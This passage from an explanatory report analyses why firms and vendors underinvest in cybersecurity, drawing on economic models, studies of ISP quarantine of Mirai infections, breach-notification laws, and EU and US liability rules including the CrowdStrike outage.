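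The attacked companies' 20% share is very uncertain. It runs from 11% to 72% across the statistical range for the customers' losses, and falls below 2% if the customers lost more than $100 billion. The table also leaves out many victims, because Crosignani and colleagues excluded government agencies, hospitals, private firms and Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine was hit hardest. *Cyber security of OT networks* puts the worldwide loss at about $10 billion. If the infected organisations bore all of that, and their customers lost only the $7.3 billion estimated by Crosignani and colleagues, the infected organisations' share would be 58%.

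Newer estimates are not necessarily more precise, because companies often cannot tell whether anyone has attacked them. Bitkom, a German industry association, estimated that data theft, espionage and sabotage cost German companies between €211 billion and €270.8 billion over twelve months. Bitkom had previously given a single figure every year for a decade (Hinton, 2026, *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*). In a year, the share of companies certain of a successful attack had fallen from 87% to 67%, while the share that suspected one but could not prove it had risen from 10% to 29%. The estimate covers much more than ransomware and does not show how much of the loss fell on outsiders.

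In the basic model, a company that bears a fifth of the loss (φ = 0.2) leaves five times the socially optimal risk. A company that bears half, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate suggests JLR did, leaves twice the optimal risk. In the earlier example of a $100 million loss, the first company would spend $1.4 million on security and the second $2.3 million, while the socially optimal amount is $3 million. A software maker that bore half a percent of the loss would spend nothing.

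## Why do vendors and buyers spend less on security than society would want?

The basic model has a single decision maker, but most systems depend on the care of several parties, and each may leave the work to the others. In Hal Varian's model of this problem, from *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), each party gains v if the system works and bears a cost of c per unit of effort. More effort makes failure less likely, though each unit helps less than the one before.

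Varian considered three ways the parties' efforts can combine. In the total effort case, reliability depends on the sum of the efforts, much as the size of a botnet depends on how many owners secure their devices. In the weakest link case, it depends on the least careful party. NotPetya, for example, could get into a company's network through a single unprotected computer. In the best shot case, it depends only on the greatest effort, as when a single researcher stopped the WannaCry worm for everyone.

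### A two-party example

Suppose two companies share a system. Effort costs $1 million per unit, and the chance of failure is exp(−x), where x is either the sum of the two companies' efforts, the smaller effort or the larger one. The first company gains $10 million if the system works, and the second gains $5 million. On its own, the first company would add effort until the expected benefit of a little more equaled its cost, which happens where 10·exp(−x) = 1, at 2.3 units and a 10% chance of failure. The second company, on its own, would stop at 1.6 units and a 20% chance.

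If security depends on the companies' total effort, the first company puts in its 2.3 units and the second puts in nothing. The first company's effort already cuts the risk to 10%, so further effort would save the second company only half of what it cost. The second company is free riding, which means relying on protection that others pay for. Together the two companies have $15 million at stake, so the social optimum is where 15·exp(−x) = 1. That takes 2.7 units of effort and leaves a risk of 6.7%.

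In the weakest link case, the second company stops at 1.6 units, and anything the first does beyond that is wasted. The less motivated company therefore sets the level for both, and the risk is 20%. Reducing the risk further requires effort from both companies, so each step costs $2 million instead of $1 million. The social optimum is then 2.0 units each, with a risk of 13.3%.

In the best shot case, the second company can again leave everything to the first. A worse outcome, in which the second company does the work, is also stable. Once the second company has put in 1.6 units, the first has an 80% chance of success without spending anything. Raising that to 90% would be worth $1 million to the first company but would cost it $2.3 million.

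| How efforts combine | Unequal companies: risk they choose | Unequal companies: social optimum | Identical companies: risk they choose | Identical companies: social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 5% |
| Weakest link | 20% | 13.3% | 10% | 10% |
| Best shot | 10% or 20% | 6.7% | 10% | 5% |

The last two columns assume that both companies gain $10 million. The gap then disappears in the weakest link case, because each company pays half the cost of a safer system and gets half the benefit. Two selfish companies therefore choose the social optimum if each trusts the other to do its part. If each expects the other to do nothing, doing nothing is also stable, because effort by one company alone achieves nothing.

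When security depends on total effort, the gap grows with the number of parties. Ten identical companies would still put in only 2.3 units between them and accept a 10% risk, while the social optimum would be 1%. Each has a tenth of the total at stake, so φ is 0.1 and the risk is ten times the optimum, as in the basic model. In a weakest link system, adding a party can reduce security because the newcomer may care less than everyone already there. Anderson and Moore concluded in 2006 that a software company should hire more testers, whose efforts add up, and fewer but better programmers, because one careless programmer can create a flaw.

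Varian also asked which legal rules would close the gap. A fine for failure works if it equals the loss to the others and falls on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply. In the total effort example, a $5 million fine makes the first company act as if it had the full $15 million at stake. Strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm no matter how careful it was, has the same effect because the first company would owe the second $5 million. The second company would then have no reason to make any effort, but its effort isn't needed in this example.

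In a weakest link system, the second company's effort is essential. If strict liability makes the first company compensate it in full, the second loses nothing when the system fails, so it makes no effort, and the system fails whatever the first company does. Varian concluded that strict liability is not enough in general and that such cases call for a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires 2.0 units of effort from each company, both will comply, since a company that fell short would be liable for the other's loss. However, the court must know the right standard, which depends on both companies' costs and gains.

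The model assumes that every party loses something when the system fails, but the owner of a hijacked camera loses almost nothing when a stranger's website goes down. The owner's v is therefore close to zero. Under Varian's analysis, the website, or a company protecting it, would then make all the effort to defend the site, which is roughly what happened with Brian Krebs's site.

### When a neighbour's carelessness makes one's own care worth less

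In the total effort case, a party can relax because others are careful. Carelessness can also spread, as *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) showed with a model first applied to airlines. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to two companies with connected networks. Suppose an unprotected company has a 20% chance of a direct break-in, which would cost it $1 million. If the other company is protected, protection is worth 20% of $1 million, or $200,000. If the other company is unprotected, there is also a 10% chance that an attack will spread from it, which the first company's own protection cannot stop. Protection is then worth only $180,000, because the company can lose the $1 million only once and has a 10% chance of losing it anyway.

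If protection costs $190,000, there are two stable outcomes. Either both companies buy it, or neither does and each has an expected loss of $280,000. In the second, worse outcome, neither company would save money by buying protection alone. To a company with ten unprotected neighbours, protection would be worth only about $70,000. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties increases.

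The bad outcome may nevertheless be cheap to correct. A subsidy of just over $10,000 would persuade the first company to protect itself. Protection would then be worth $200,000 to the second company, which would buy it without a subsidy, and the first would keep its protection even after its subsidy ended. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended the model to parties that differ and worked out when a change by a few of them leads the rest to change too.

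This differs from an ordinary external cost. Unlike the owner of a camera used to attack strangers, a company in the bad outcome would be better off if everyone invested, so it has a reason to join an agreement or support a common standard.

### How much more should a company spend?

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a widely used model of security investment in 2002. They found that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without any protection. The basic model has the same ceiling. Its best spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(x)/x, where x = k·p₀·L, and this ratio peaks at 1/e when x = e. But the ceiling depends on the curve. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that a curve meeting Gordon and Loeb's conditions could justify spending up to 50%.

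Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou included outsiders' losses in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), which raises the ceiling on security spending by 37% of the expected external loss. In the earlier example of a $100 million loss, the expected loss without protection is $20 million. A maker with φ = 0.1 bears $2 million of that, so its own ceiling is about $0.7 million, while society's is $7.4 million.

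The social optimum can be below the ceiling, as in that example, where it was $3.0 million. The amount by which a particular company should raise its spending can also exceed 37% of the external loss. Suppose a company's own expected loss is $1 million and, as in the basic model, the first dollar of protection saves only a dollar, so the company spends nothing. If outsiders expect to lose another $1 million, the social optimum is about $0.7 million, or 69% of the external loss. The 37% rule is therefore more useful for ruling out excessive budgets than for setting one.

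All these models take the risky activity as given and solve for how much to spend on making it safer. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses both its security spending and how widely to deploy an AI system. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive but gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. A more capable system also needs access to more data and more authority to act, unless the firm has good controls. A breach can hurt customers, partners and critical infrastructure, and the firm ignores that harm.

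In one illustration, with values chosen to represent financial services, a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. A firm facing no cyber risk would deploy 4 units of AI, while a firm that faces the risk but counts only its own losses would deploy 1.84. Choi's formula gives about 0.53 units for a planner who counts everyone's losses and controls both deployment and security. The planner would spend 1.24 on security for each unit of AI, about twice the 0.58 spent by the firm that counts only its own losses.

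In total, though, the firm spends more on security than the planner would, 1.07 against 0.65, because it deploys so much more AI. A company with a large security budget may therefore still be taking too little care. A regulator that could limit deployment but not improve security would allow only 0.26 units, because the firm would still protect each unit too little.

Choi assumed the losses to outsiders in these illustrations and did not estimate how much AI any industry deploys. The model also covers only harm from attackers who compromise a company's AI system, not harm that a system causes without an attacker.

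### What software vendors stand to lose

Vendors have some reason to sell secure software even when outsiders bear most of the damage. In 2007, Michel van Eeten and Johannes Bauer led a team that interviewed 57 professionals in six countries about how their organisations dealt with malicious software. Bauer and van Eeten (2009), in *Securing Cyberspace*, concluded that the cost of repairing flaws after release gave vendors a strong incentive to prevent them. A vendor has to develop each repair, test it on many versions of a product and distribute it, so prevention is often cheaper. Reputation matters too, and Bauer and van Eeten cited the security improvements from Windows 2000 to Windows XP and Vista as evidence of this.

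Other incentives work against security. Testing delays a product's release, and an early lead can decide who wins a market where customers prefer whatever product most other people use. Ross Anderson attributed to this pressure the approach he summed up in 2001 as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Security can also conflict with features, compatibility and users' freedom to do as they like. Software licences usually require the customer to agree not to hold the vendor responsible for financial losses. This binds only the customer, but a stranger harmed by the software has no contract with the vendor to rely on.

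In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal estimated how much vendors lose when a flaw becomes public. For 147 announcements, they compared the vendor's share price with the price expected from the market's movement. On average, a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value, or $860 million. The loss was larger for severe flaws, small vendors, and vendors with more competitors, and when no patch was ready when the flaw was announced.

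This is evidence that vendors have something at stake. If investors were right, an average flaw would justify spending a great deal on prevention. But an average loss of $860 million at 0.6% implies an average market value of more than $140 billion, so very large companies dominate the dollar figure. Telang and Wattal also relied partly on newspaper reports, which probably cover the more serious flaws. The fall in price reflects what investors expect the vendor to lose, mainly in repair costs and sales, which may have little to do with the harm to strangers. The fall also gives vendors a reason to have a repair ready before a flaw becomes public, and perhaps to keep the flaw quiet.

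Competition can both strengthen and weaken a vendor's incentive to invest in security. A published flaw costs a vendor more in a competitive market, as Telang and Wattal found, because customers can switch to a rival. But Bauer and van Eeten expected competition to weaken security beyond a minimum level, because a vendor with many rivals hurries more to release its product. Both effects can occur in the same company, which rushes its product out and then fixes it quickly.

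### Does an external cost prove that spending is too low?

*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado, 2012) argued that an external cost does not by itself prove that a market has failed. Dourado wrote the paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and criticised van Eeten and Bauer in it. By his definition, a market fails only if people miss a trade that would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. An external cost may be visible even when no such trade is available.

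Dourado's argument starts from the work of the economist Ronald Coase. If one party gains $10 by doing $5 of harm to another, preventing the harm would make the two of them worse off in total. If the harm is greater than the cost of preventing it, they can bargain. Dourado used Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. When a fence costs less than the crops are worth, the rancher will pay for it if the law makes him liable for the damage, and the farmer will pay for it if the law doesn't. Steven Cheung found a similar arrangement when he talked to beekeepers and apple growers. Growers routinely paid for pollination, though economists had cited the case as a market failure for 20 years because they thought the bees pollinated the orchards for free.

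Bargaining works only when rights are clear and agreements are easy to reach. The victims of a botnet cannot bargain with thousands of device owners in other countries whom they cannot identify. Dourado accepted that bargaining is often impractical and suggested several other ways an externality might resolve itself.

A business may take account of an externality when the people harmed are its own customers. Smokers in a bar annoy non-smokers, but the owner wants both groups' business and will choose the smoking rule that they value most. Similarly, an internet provider that lets infected machines stay online risks slower service for its other customers, who may leave. The comparison is reasonable for damage within one provider's network, but Mirai's attacks mostly crossed network borders and harmed people outside.

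Providers can also put pressure on each other. Dourado cited van Eeten and Bauer's own interviews, in which security staff described informal networks of trusted contacts. A provider that ignored complaints risked losing the others' cooperation or having them block its traffic. Dourado compared this to the fishing and irrigation communities studied by Elinor Ostrom, who found that people who deal with each other repeatedly can often protect a shared resource without government help. He warned that making providers legally liable for botnet damage could replace this cooperation with lawsuits.

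Dourado suggested that the victims of attacks that flood a website may be the ones who can avoid the harm most cheaply. During the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, a Georgian newspaper under attack moved to Blogger, a service that runs on Google's large network. He thought such hosting would cost much less than training users to avoid infection. Krebs made a similar move in 2016, but only after his site had been down for days. Dourado's comparison also uses an expensive alternative. A manufacturer that gives each camera its own password protects every potential victim at once and takes up none of the buyers' time.

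Dourado argues that an external benefit may be large in total but zero for the next dollar spent. In his example, everyone benefits when children learn to read, but all children learn by sixth grade and none leave school before ninth, so subsidizing longer schooling would not benefit others any further. Similarly, a bank might buy so much security to protect itself that spending more would do nothing for anyone else.

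In the basic model, one more dollar spent on security at the private optimum saves the maker one dollar and saves everyone together, including the maker, 1/φ dollars, where φ is the share of the loss the maker bears. If the maker bears half the loss, outsiders gain $1 from that dollar, and if it bears a tenth, they gain $9. Outsiders gain nothing only if the maker bears the whole loss or if further spending would no longer reduce the risk to them. The second condition may hold for a company that has already taken every useful precaution, but it did not hold for makers who shipped cameras with the password "123456".

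Dourado asked for examples of worthwhile precautions that companies running critical infrastructure neglect. He thought that if these companies spent too little, it was probably because they didn't know what else would help. NotPetya partly supports this view. The companies that had left Windows unpatched had a lot to lose themselves, so a small φ is not the main explanation.

Dourado's evidence that companies already spend enough is weaker. In a 2004 survey, 63% of financial firms reported raising their security budgets in the past year, and Kevin Soo Hoo estimated in 2000 that companies earned a lower return on additional security than on other technology. Neither finding accounts for the losses that additional security would spare outsiders. Dourado described the evidence of a market failure as weak but did not claim to have shown that none exists.

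He was also sceptical of laws that require companies to tell customers about data breaches, because customers who care can choose a company that promises to tell them. But in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 Bank of Canada model, companies try to attract clients by signalling that they invest in security, and still invest too little because clients cannot see the investment itself. In that model, either a minimum standard or a rule that moves losses from clients to companies corrects the problem.

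### Can ignoring security advice be sensible?

Herley (2009), a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users are right to reject much of the security advice they receive, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. Security experts, by contrast, often describe users as lazy for choosing weak passwords and ignoring warnings. Herley used the word "externalities" broadly, to include the time and effort that users spend protecting themselves.

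Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours recovering. That averages six minutes per user per year, so advice that prevented the attack would save time only if it took each user less than about one second a day. Herley valued an hour of users' time at twice the US minimum wage, or $14.50. At that rate, advice that took 180 million American internet users an hour each per year would cost $2.6 billion a year, and would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile.

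Much of the advice Herley examined fell short of this. The US government's computer emergency team offered users 51 tips, each linked to at least a page of text. An earlier study had found that a typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so using a different password for each account would mean remembering about four times as many. Strong passwords do nothing against criminals who trick users into revealing them or record what they type. Herley estimated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the cost would be about a hundred times the total losses from such fraud. Banks bore most of those losses, since US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the theft within two days.

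A user who ignores security advice is therefore not necessarily underinvesting, even from society's point of view. Herley included the banks' losses in several of his comparisons, and the advice was still not worth following. But his examples are mostly about online fraud, where the victim is the user or the user's bank. Counting the harm that a hijacked device does to strangers can make the advice worth following.

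Changing a camera's factory password might take five minutes, worth about $1.20 at Herley's rate. Preventing just 1% of the $125 of damage per device in the earlier illustration would have justified that time. But the manufacturer could have saved millions of owners the trouble, so Herley's argument is at least as much a case for secure products as against security advice.

### Who absorbs the cost of malicious software?

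The interviews in *Economics of Malware*, an OECD working paper by van Eeten and Bauer (2008), give a more detailed answer to Dourado than theory can. Van Eeten and Bauer found that every type of company they studied bore at least some of the costs that its security decisions imposed on others. They distinguished costs that stay with the decision maker, costs that fall on another party able to limit them, and costs that fall on parties who can do little about them or on society at large. The first kind was rare, because almost everything on the internet depends on something else.

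Banks were the best example of a party that absorbs other people's costs and can limit them. Many said they refunded all losses from online fraud, including losses that began with a customer's infected computer or a flaw in somebody else's software. A bank can reduce this fraud by changing how customers log in and make payments. It could make online banking much safer, but the inconvenience would drive some customers away, and banks expected to lose more from that than from fraud. Van Eeten and Bauer thought the resulting level of security might be close to the social optimum if the banks refunded everything. This supports Dourado's argument, since the external cost is easy to see but the bank already takes it into account.

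Internet providers absorbed less of the cost of insecurity. They had once argued that filtering their customers' email would violate privacy, but changed their minds when spam began to overload their equipment and help desks. They also had to stay off blacklists of addresses that send spam or malicious software. Other providers use these lists to block traffic, and in extreme cases may block an entire provider. At the same time, dealing with infected customers was expensive. Some providers estimated that each call from a customer to the help desk cost them about $12, and each call to a customer about $18.

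Most providers estimated that others complained about only a few percent of the infected machines on their networks. This limits the effect of the informal pressure Dourado describes, because providers cannot punish each other for infections that nobody reports. A provider also has little reason to look for the unreported machines if it must then make an $18 call about each one it finds.

End users, including some large organisations as well as households, caused most of the costs that nobody absorbed. These costs fell on the businesses that had to buy protection against botnets, on the police, and on society in general if people became slower to trust online services. When the Dutch internet provider XS4All offered its customers security services, fewer than 10% signed up, and it eventually turned on some of the protection by default. Malicious software often steals from the owner of the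 infected machine too, so Van Eeten and Bauer attributed part of the problem to ignorance, which better information could reduce.

The interviews took place almost a decade before Mirai, and the researchers relied on what companies said about their own behaviour. They did not measure how far security fell short of the social optimum, but their findings do show that the gap varies a great deal with who bears the costs. Van Eeten and Bauer concluded that governments should strengthen the existing ways that costs return to those who cause them, and create new ones where possible. A government that did this would not have to decide how much security is enough.

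## Which measures have shifted the costs of insecure software, and did security improve?

Governments, internet providers and insurers have tried several ways to shift the cost of insecure software to those who can prevent it. The best evidence is for internet providers' measures, because researchers tested one of them in a randomised experiment.

### Quarantine for infected customers

An internet provider can quarantine an infected connection, allowing access to only a short list of websites until the customer deals with the problem. This gives the owner of a hijacked camera a reason to act. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested this with a European provider that had several million customers. Almost 88% of the Mirai-infected addresses they observed worldwide belonged to consumer broadband networks, so such providers could reach most of the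 owners.

The provider received daily reports of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks hijacked machines. Starting in November 2017, the researchers randomly assigned customers in those reports to one of three groups. The first went into quarantine, where any attempt to browse the web led to a page of clean-up instructions. The second received instructions only by email, and the third heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers also followed customers outside the experiment, who appear in the last three rows of the table.

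| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No message | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine, with older instructions | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Provider's budget brand, no message | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Provider's business customers, no message | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Emails made no measurable difference. Quarantine raised the clean-up rate by 18 percentage points compared with sending no message, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.036). But the groups were small, and a rough 95% range for the improvement is 3 to 33 points.

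Three-quarters of the customers who were told nothing also got rid of Mirai, probably in part because switching a device off removes it. In the researchers' lab, Mirai reinfected most of the vulnerable devices within an hour of a restart, but only 5 of the 97 customers quarantined earlier had another infection in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why so few were reinfected, and they expected lower clean-up rates once malware could survive a restart.

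Quarantine worked even though many owners misunderstood the problem. About a third told the provider they had run a virus scanner on a computer, which does not remove malware from a camera, but around 40% said they had disconnected a device.

Quarantining customers raised the provider's support costs. Of the 40 quarantined customers in the experiment, 21 phoned the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email. At the $12 per call that providers had quoted to van Eeten and Bauer, the extra calls would cost $5.40 per quarantined customer, or about $36 for each additional device cleaned. That excludes the cost of the quarantine system and of the staff who answered emails and forms. Some customers who ran small businesses from home lost income. Of the 76 people interviewed, 12% were dissatisfied or angry, though 22% said they were satisfied.

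Few providers had quarantine systems, because most of the benefit goes to strangers and annoyed customers may leave. Çetin and colleagues thought governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks. Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, pointed out that providers do have one reason of their own to act, since they supplied many of the infected devices as customers' routers. Using more than four years of data, they also found fewer Mirai infections at providers whose networks were better run in general. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since well-run providers may differ in other ways too.

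### Publishing flaws and breaches

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor because its customers and investors learn about it too. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws recorded by SecurityFocus and by CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems. It found that, at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. For a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, multiplying that chance by 2.4 would cut the average wait from 50 days to about 21. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), found that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days, a similar reduction to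 the one in this example.

Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and flaws that CERT had not disclosed more slowly. But a patch protects customers only once they install it, and attackers read the same announcements. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 exploited flaws. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals gained a head start and companies did not fix the problem with any greater urgency. The two findings are compatible, because describing a flaw is different from publishing a tool that exploits it, and vendors write patches while customers install them. The findings support a common compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fixed delay.

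Breach-notification laws put similar pressure on companies that lose personal data. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003 and required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, described such laws as a way to reduce an externality, because the bad publicity from having to admit to a breach gives a company a reason to spend more on preventing the next one.

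Data breach disclosure laws have had a small measured effect on identity theft. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008) compared American states that had adopted such laws with states that had not. The average reduction was about 2%, according to Schneier, and was not statistically significant. When a trade publication reported that the laws did not work, Shostack objected in *Please read more carefully* that the data might be too poor to reveal an effect. The journal version of the 2008 paper (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) put the reduction at 6.1% of the identity theft that breaches cause.

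Identity theft cost Americans and their companies $56 billion in 2005, according to the figure Romanosky and colleagues cite, so even a 2% cut would save more than $1 billion a year. A larger effect was unlikely because at most 35% of known identity thefts came from company breaches, and because victims rarely learn which company lost their data and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

Breach notification laws differ from state to state. According to Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, some require companies to tell regulators and credit agencies as well as customers, some let victims sue, and some apply only if the company thinks harm is likely. An average effect across all of them can hide the ones that work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still called the question of whether these laws work "far from settled".

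### Rules on default passwords

A product rule sets requirements for the maker and imposes a fine for breaking them, whether or not anyone has been harmed. California's law on connected devices, which took effect in January 2020, requires reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network satisfies the rule if it has a unique password or makes the user set a new one before first use. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so the owner of a website attacked through insecure cameras cannot sue under it.

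Since April 29, 2024, Britain has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices and required makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A maker that saves £1 per camera by giving a million cameras the same password gains £1 million, so a £10 million fine is enough to deter it if the chance of paying is above one in ten.

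The effect of these laws on botnets is hard to measure because the laws do not cover older cameras or those sold elsewhere. The Aisuru botnet set its traffic records in late 2025, after both laws had taken effect, but those records show little about whether new cameras in Britain or California are safer. Protecting cameras against software flaws, as opposed to weak passwords, also requires makers to issue updates for years after the sale.

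### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) goes much further than the password laws because it covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the European Union that has a data connection. Its preamble justifies the Act partly by the costs that weak security and missing updates create for "users and society". It also says that even unimportant products need protection because an attacker can use one to get into something else.

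The EU's Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024, but as of December 2026 most of its duties do not yet apply. The main duty on manufacturers so far is to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents affecting their products. This duty began on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

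The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than to the public, so they embarrass manufacturers less than publication would. But they can help the authorities warn others at risk. After less than three months, it is too early to tell whether manufacturers are fixing flaws faster.

The duties that address insecure cameras like those Mirai infected begin on December 11, 2027. Products must then reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings (Danish Standards, *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025). Manufacturers must also supply security updates throughout a support period, and an outside body must assess some of the riskier products (Cyber Exchange, *From Across the Channel*, 2026). The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

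Manufacturers complain that they have too little time to prepare. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, asked the EU in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) to tie the Act's dates to the availability of the technical standards that explain how to comply. Only the first standard had appeared by November 18, 2026, and more than 30 others were in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first sets general principles, and standards for particular products are to follow. A manufacturer that must redesign a router has a fair complaint if the router standard arrives a few months before the deadline. But each year of delay also means another year of insecure products being sold, and those products may stay in use for a decade.

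### Liability for defective software in Europe

Liability makes the maker pay the victim, so it could in principle raise φ directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate some victims of defective products, including software and AI systems, regardless of fault. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the directive is likely to lead to more claims.

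Many countries were running late. In a survey published less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

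Under the directive, victims can claim compensation even if they did not buy the product. A passer-by injured by a hacked car can claim from its manufacturer, as can a neighbour whose house burns down because of a hacked heater. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract, and it owes the victim full compensation even if a hacker exploited the defect. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

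However, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers only damage "suffered by natural persons" and excludes purely financial losses. The European Parliament's summary lists three kinds of loss: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work.

Most of the harm described so far falls outside these limits. An online shop that loses sales when hijacked cameras flood its website cannot claim, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. The same applies to the 233 corporate customers in the NotPetya case, Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, and Akamai, which had protected Brian Krebs's site. A patient injured because ransomware delayed treatment might have a claim, but would have to link the injury to a defect in a particular product. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853*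 (2024) leaves open claims under national contract law and for fault, so businesses may recover some losses that way. For a maker of cheap cameras, though, φ will stay close to zero for attacks on websites, and the fines in the Cyber Resilience Act will matter more than the new liability.

### The American proposal and the CrowdStrike outage

The White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a broader change, a law to stop software makers with market power from using contracts to escape all liability. The law would also have set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses and shielded companies from liability if they followed secure development practices. This resembles the negligence rule in Varian's model, because a company that met the standard would owe nothing.

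Congress did not pass such a law before the administration changed in January 2025. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a plan, made in the last days of the previous administration, to require government software suppliers to submit proof of secure development. The remaining law is mostly older. It lets the Justice Department pursue a supplier that misleads the government about security, and in July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. The government was the customer in that case, and a third party harmed by the same machines would receive nothing from the settlement.

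A lawsuit by Delta Air Lines is testing how well contracts protect vendors. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crash was an accident rather than an attack, but the question of who pays is the same. Delta cancelled around 7,000 flights and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability in the "single-digit millions". If the court enforces the cap, CrowdStrike would bear less than 2% of the losses Delta claims.

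Delta argued that the cap did not apply because CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, and that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let that claim and most of the others go ahead. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, and a merely careless vendor could still rely on the cap. Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. Some of them sued the company, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025 because federal airline law barred their claims.

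CrowdStrike nevertheless had strong reasons to change. Its shares fell 11% on the day of the outage and kept falling for two weeks. Soon afterwards it began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. The outage was embarrassing because CrowdStrike's role was widely known. A camera maker whose products join a botnet rarely gets the same attention.

### Objections to making vendors liable

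Much of the world's software depends on code that volunteers give away, and many of them would stop publishing it if they could be sued for flaws. European lawmakers largely accepted this objection to liability. Both the Cyber Resilience Act and the liability directive exempt free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that sells a product containing such code is responsible for that product. Foundations and other organisations that support important open-source projects have lighter duties under the Act.

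However, it is not always obvious whether a programmer counts as a volunteer or a business. Under the European Union's text, charging more than cost for technical support can count as commercial activity. So can accepting donations beyond a project's costs, if the aim is profit. A programmer who earns a modest income from a popular tool may need a lawyer to find out which rules apply.

Another objection is that liability slows innovation. Vendors would test for longer, release fewer products and buy more insurance, and small companies would find this hardest. The rule is meant to delay products that would do more harm than good. The objection is stronger where courts or regulators demand more care than the harm justifies, or where companies cannot predict what they will demand. The American proposal addressed this by protecting careful companies. The European directive gives manufacturers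 a defence if they can show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. But countries can drop this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

Vendors also argue that the attacker, who acts deliberately, should pay. The attacker is to blame, but criminals are often abroad, unidentified or unable to pay. A vendor can also foresee that someone will try an obvious password, and courts have long held people responsible for failing to prevent foreseeable crimes. In 1970, for instance, an American appeals court found a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway that the landlord had left unguarded despite earlier assaults.

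Liability is harder to assign when other people could also have prevented the harm. Making Microsoft pay for all the damage from NotPetya, for example, would have compensated even companies that had not installed its fix. The European directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so users still have some reason to install updates.

### Have insurers raised security?

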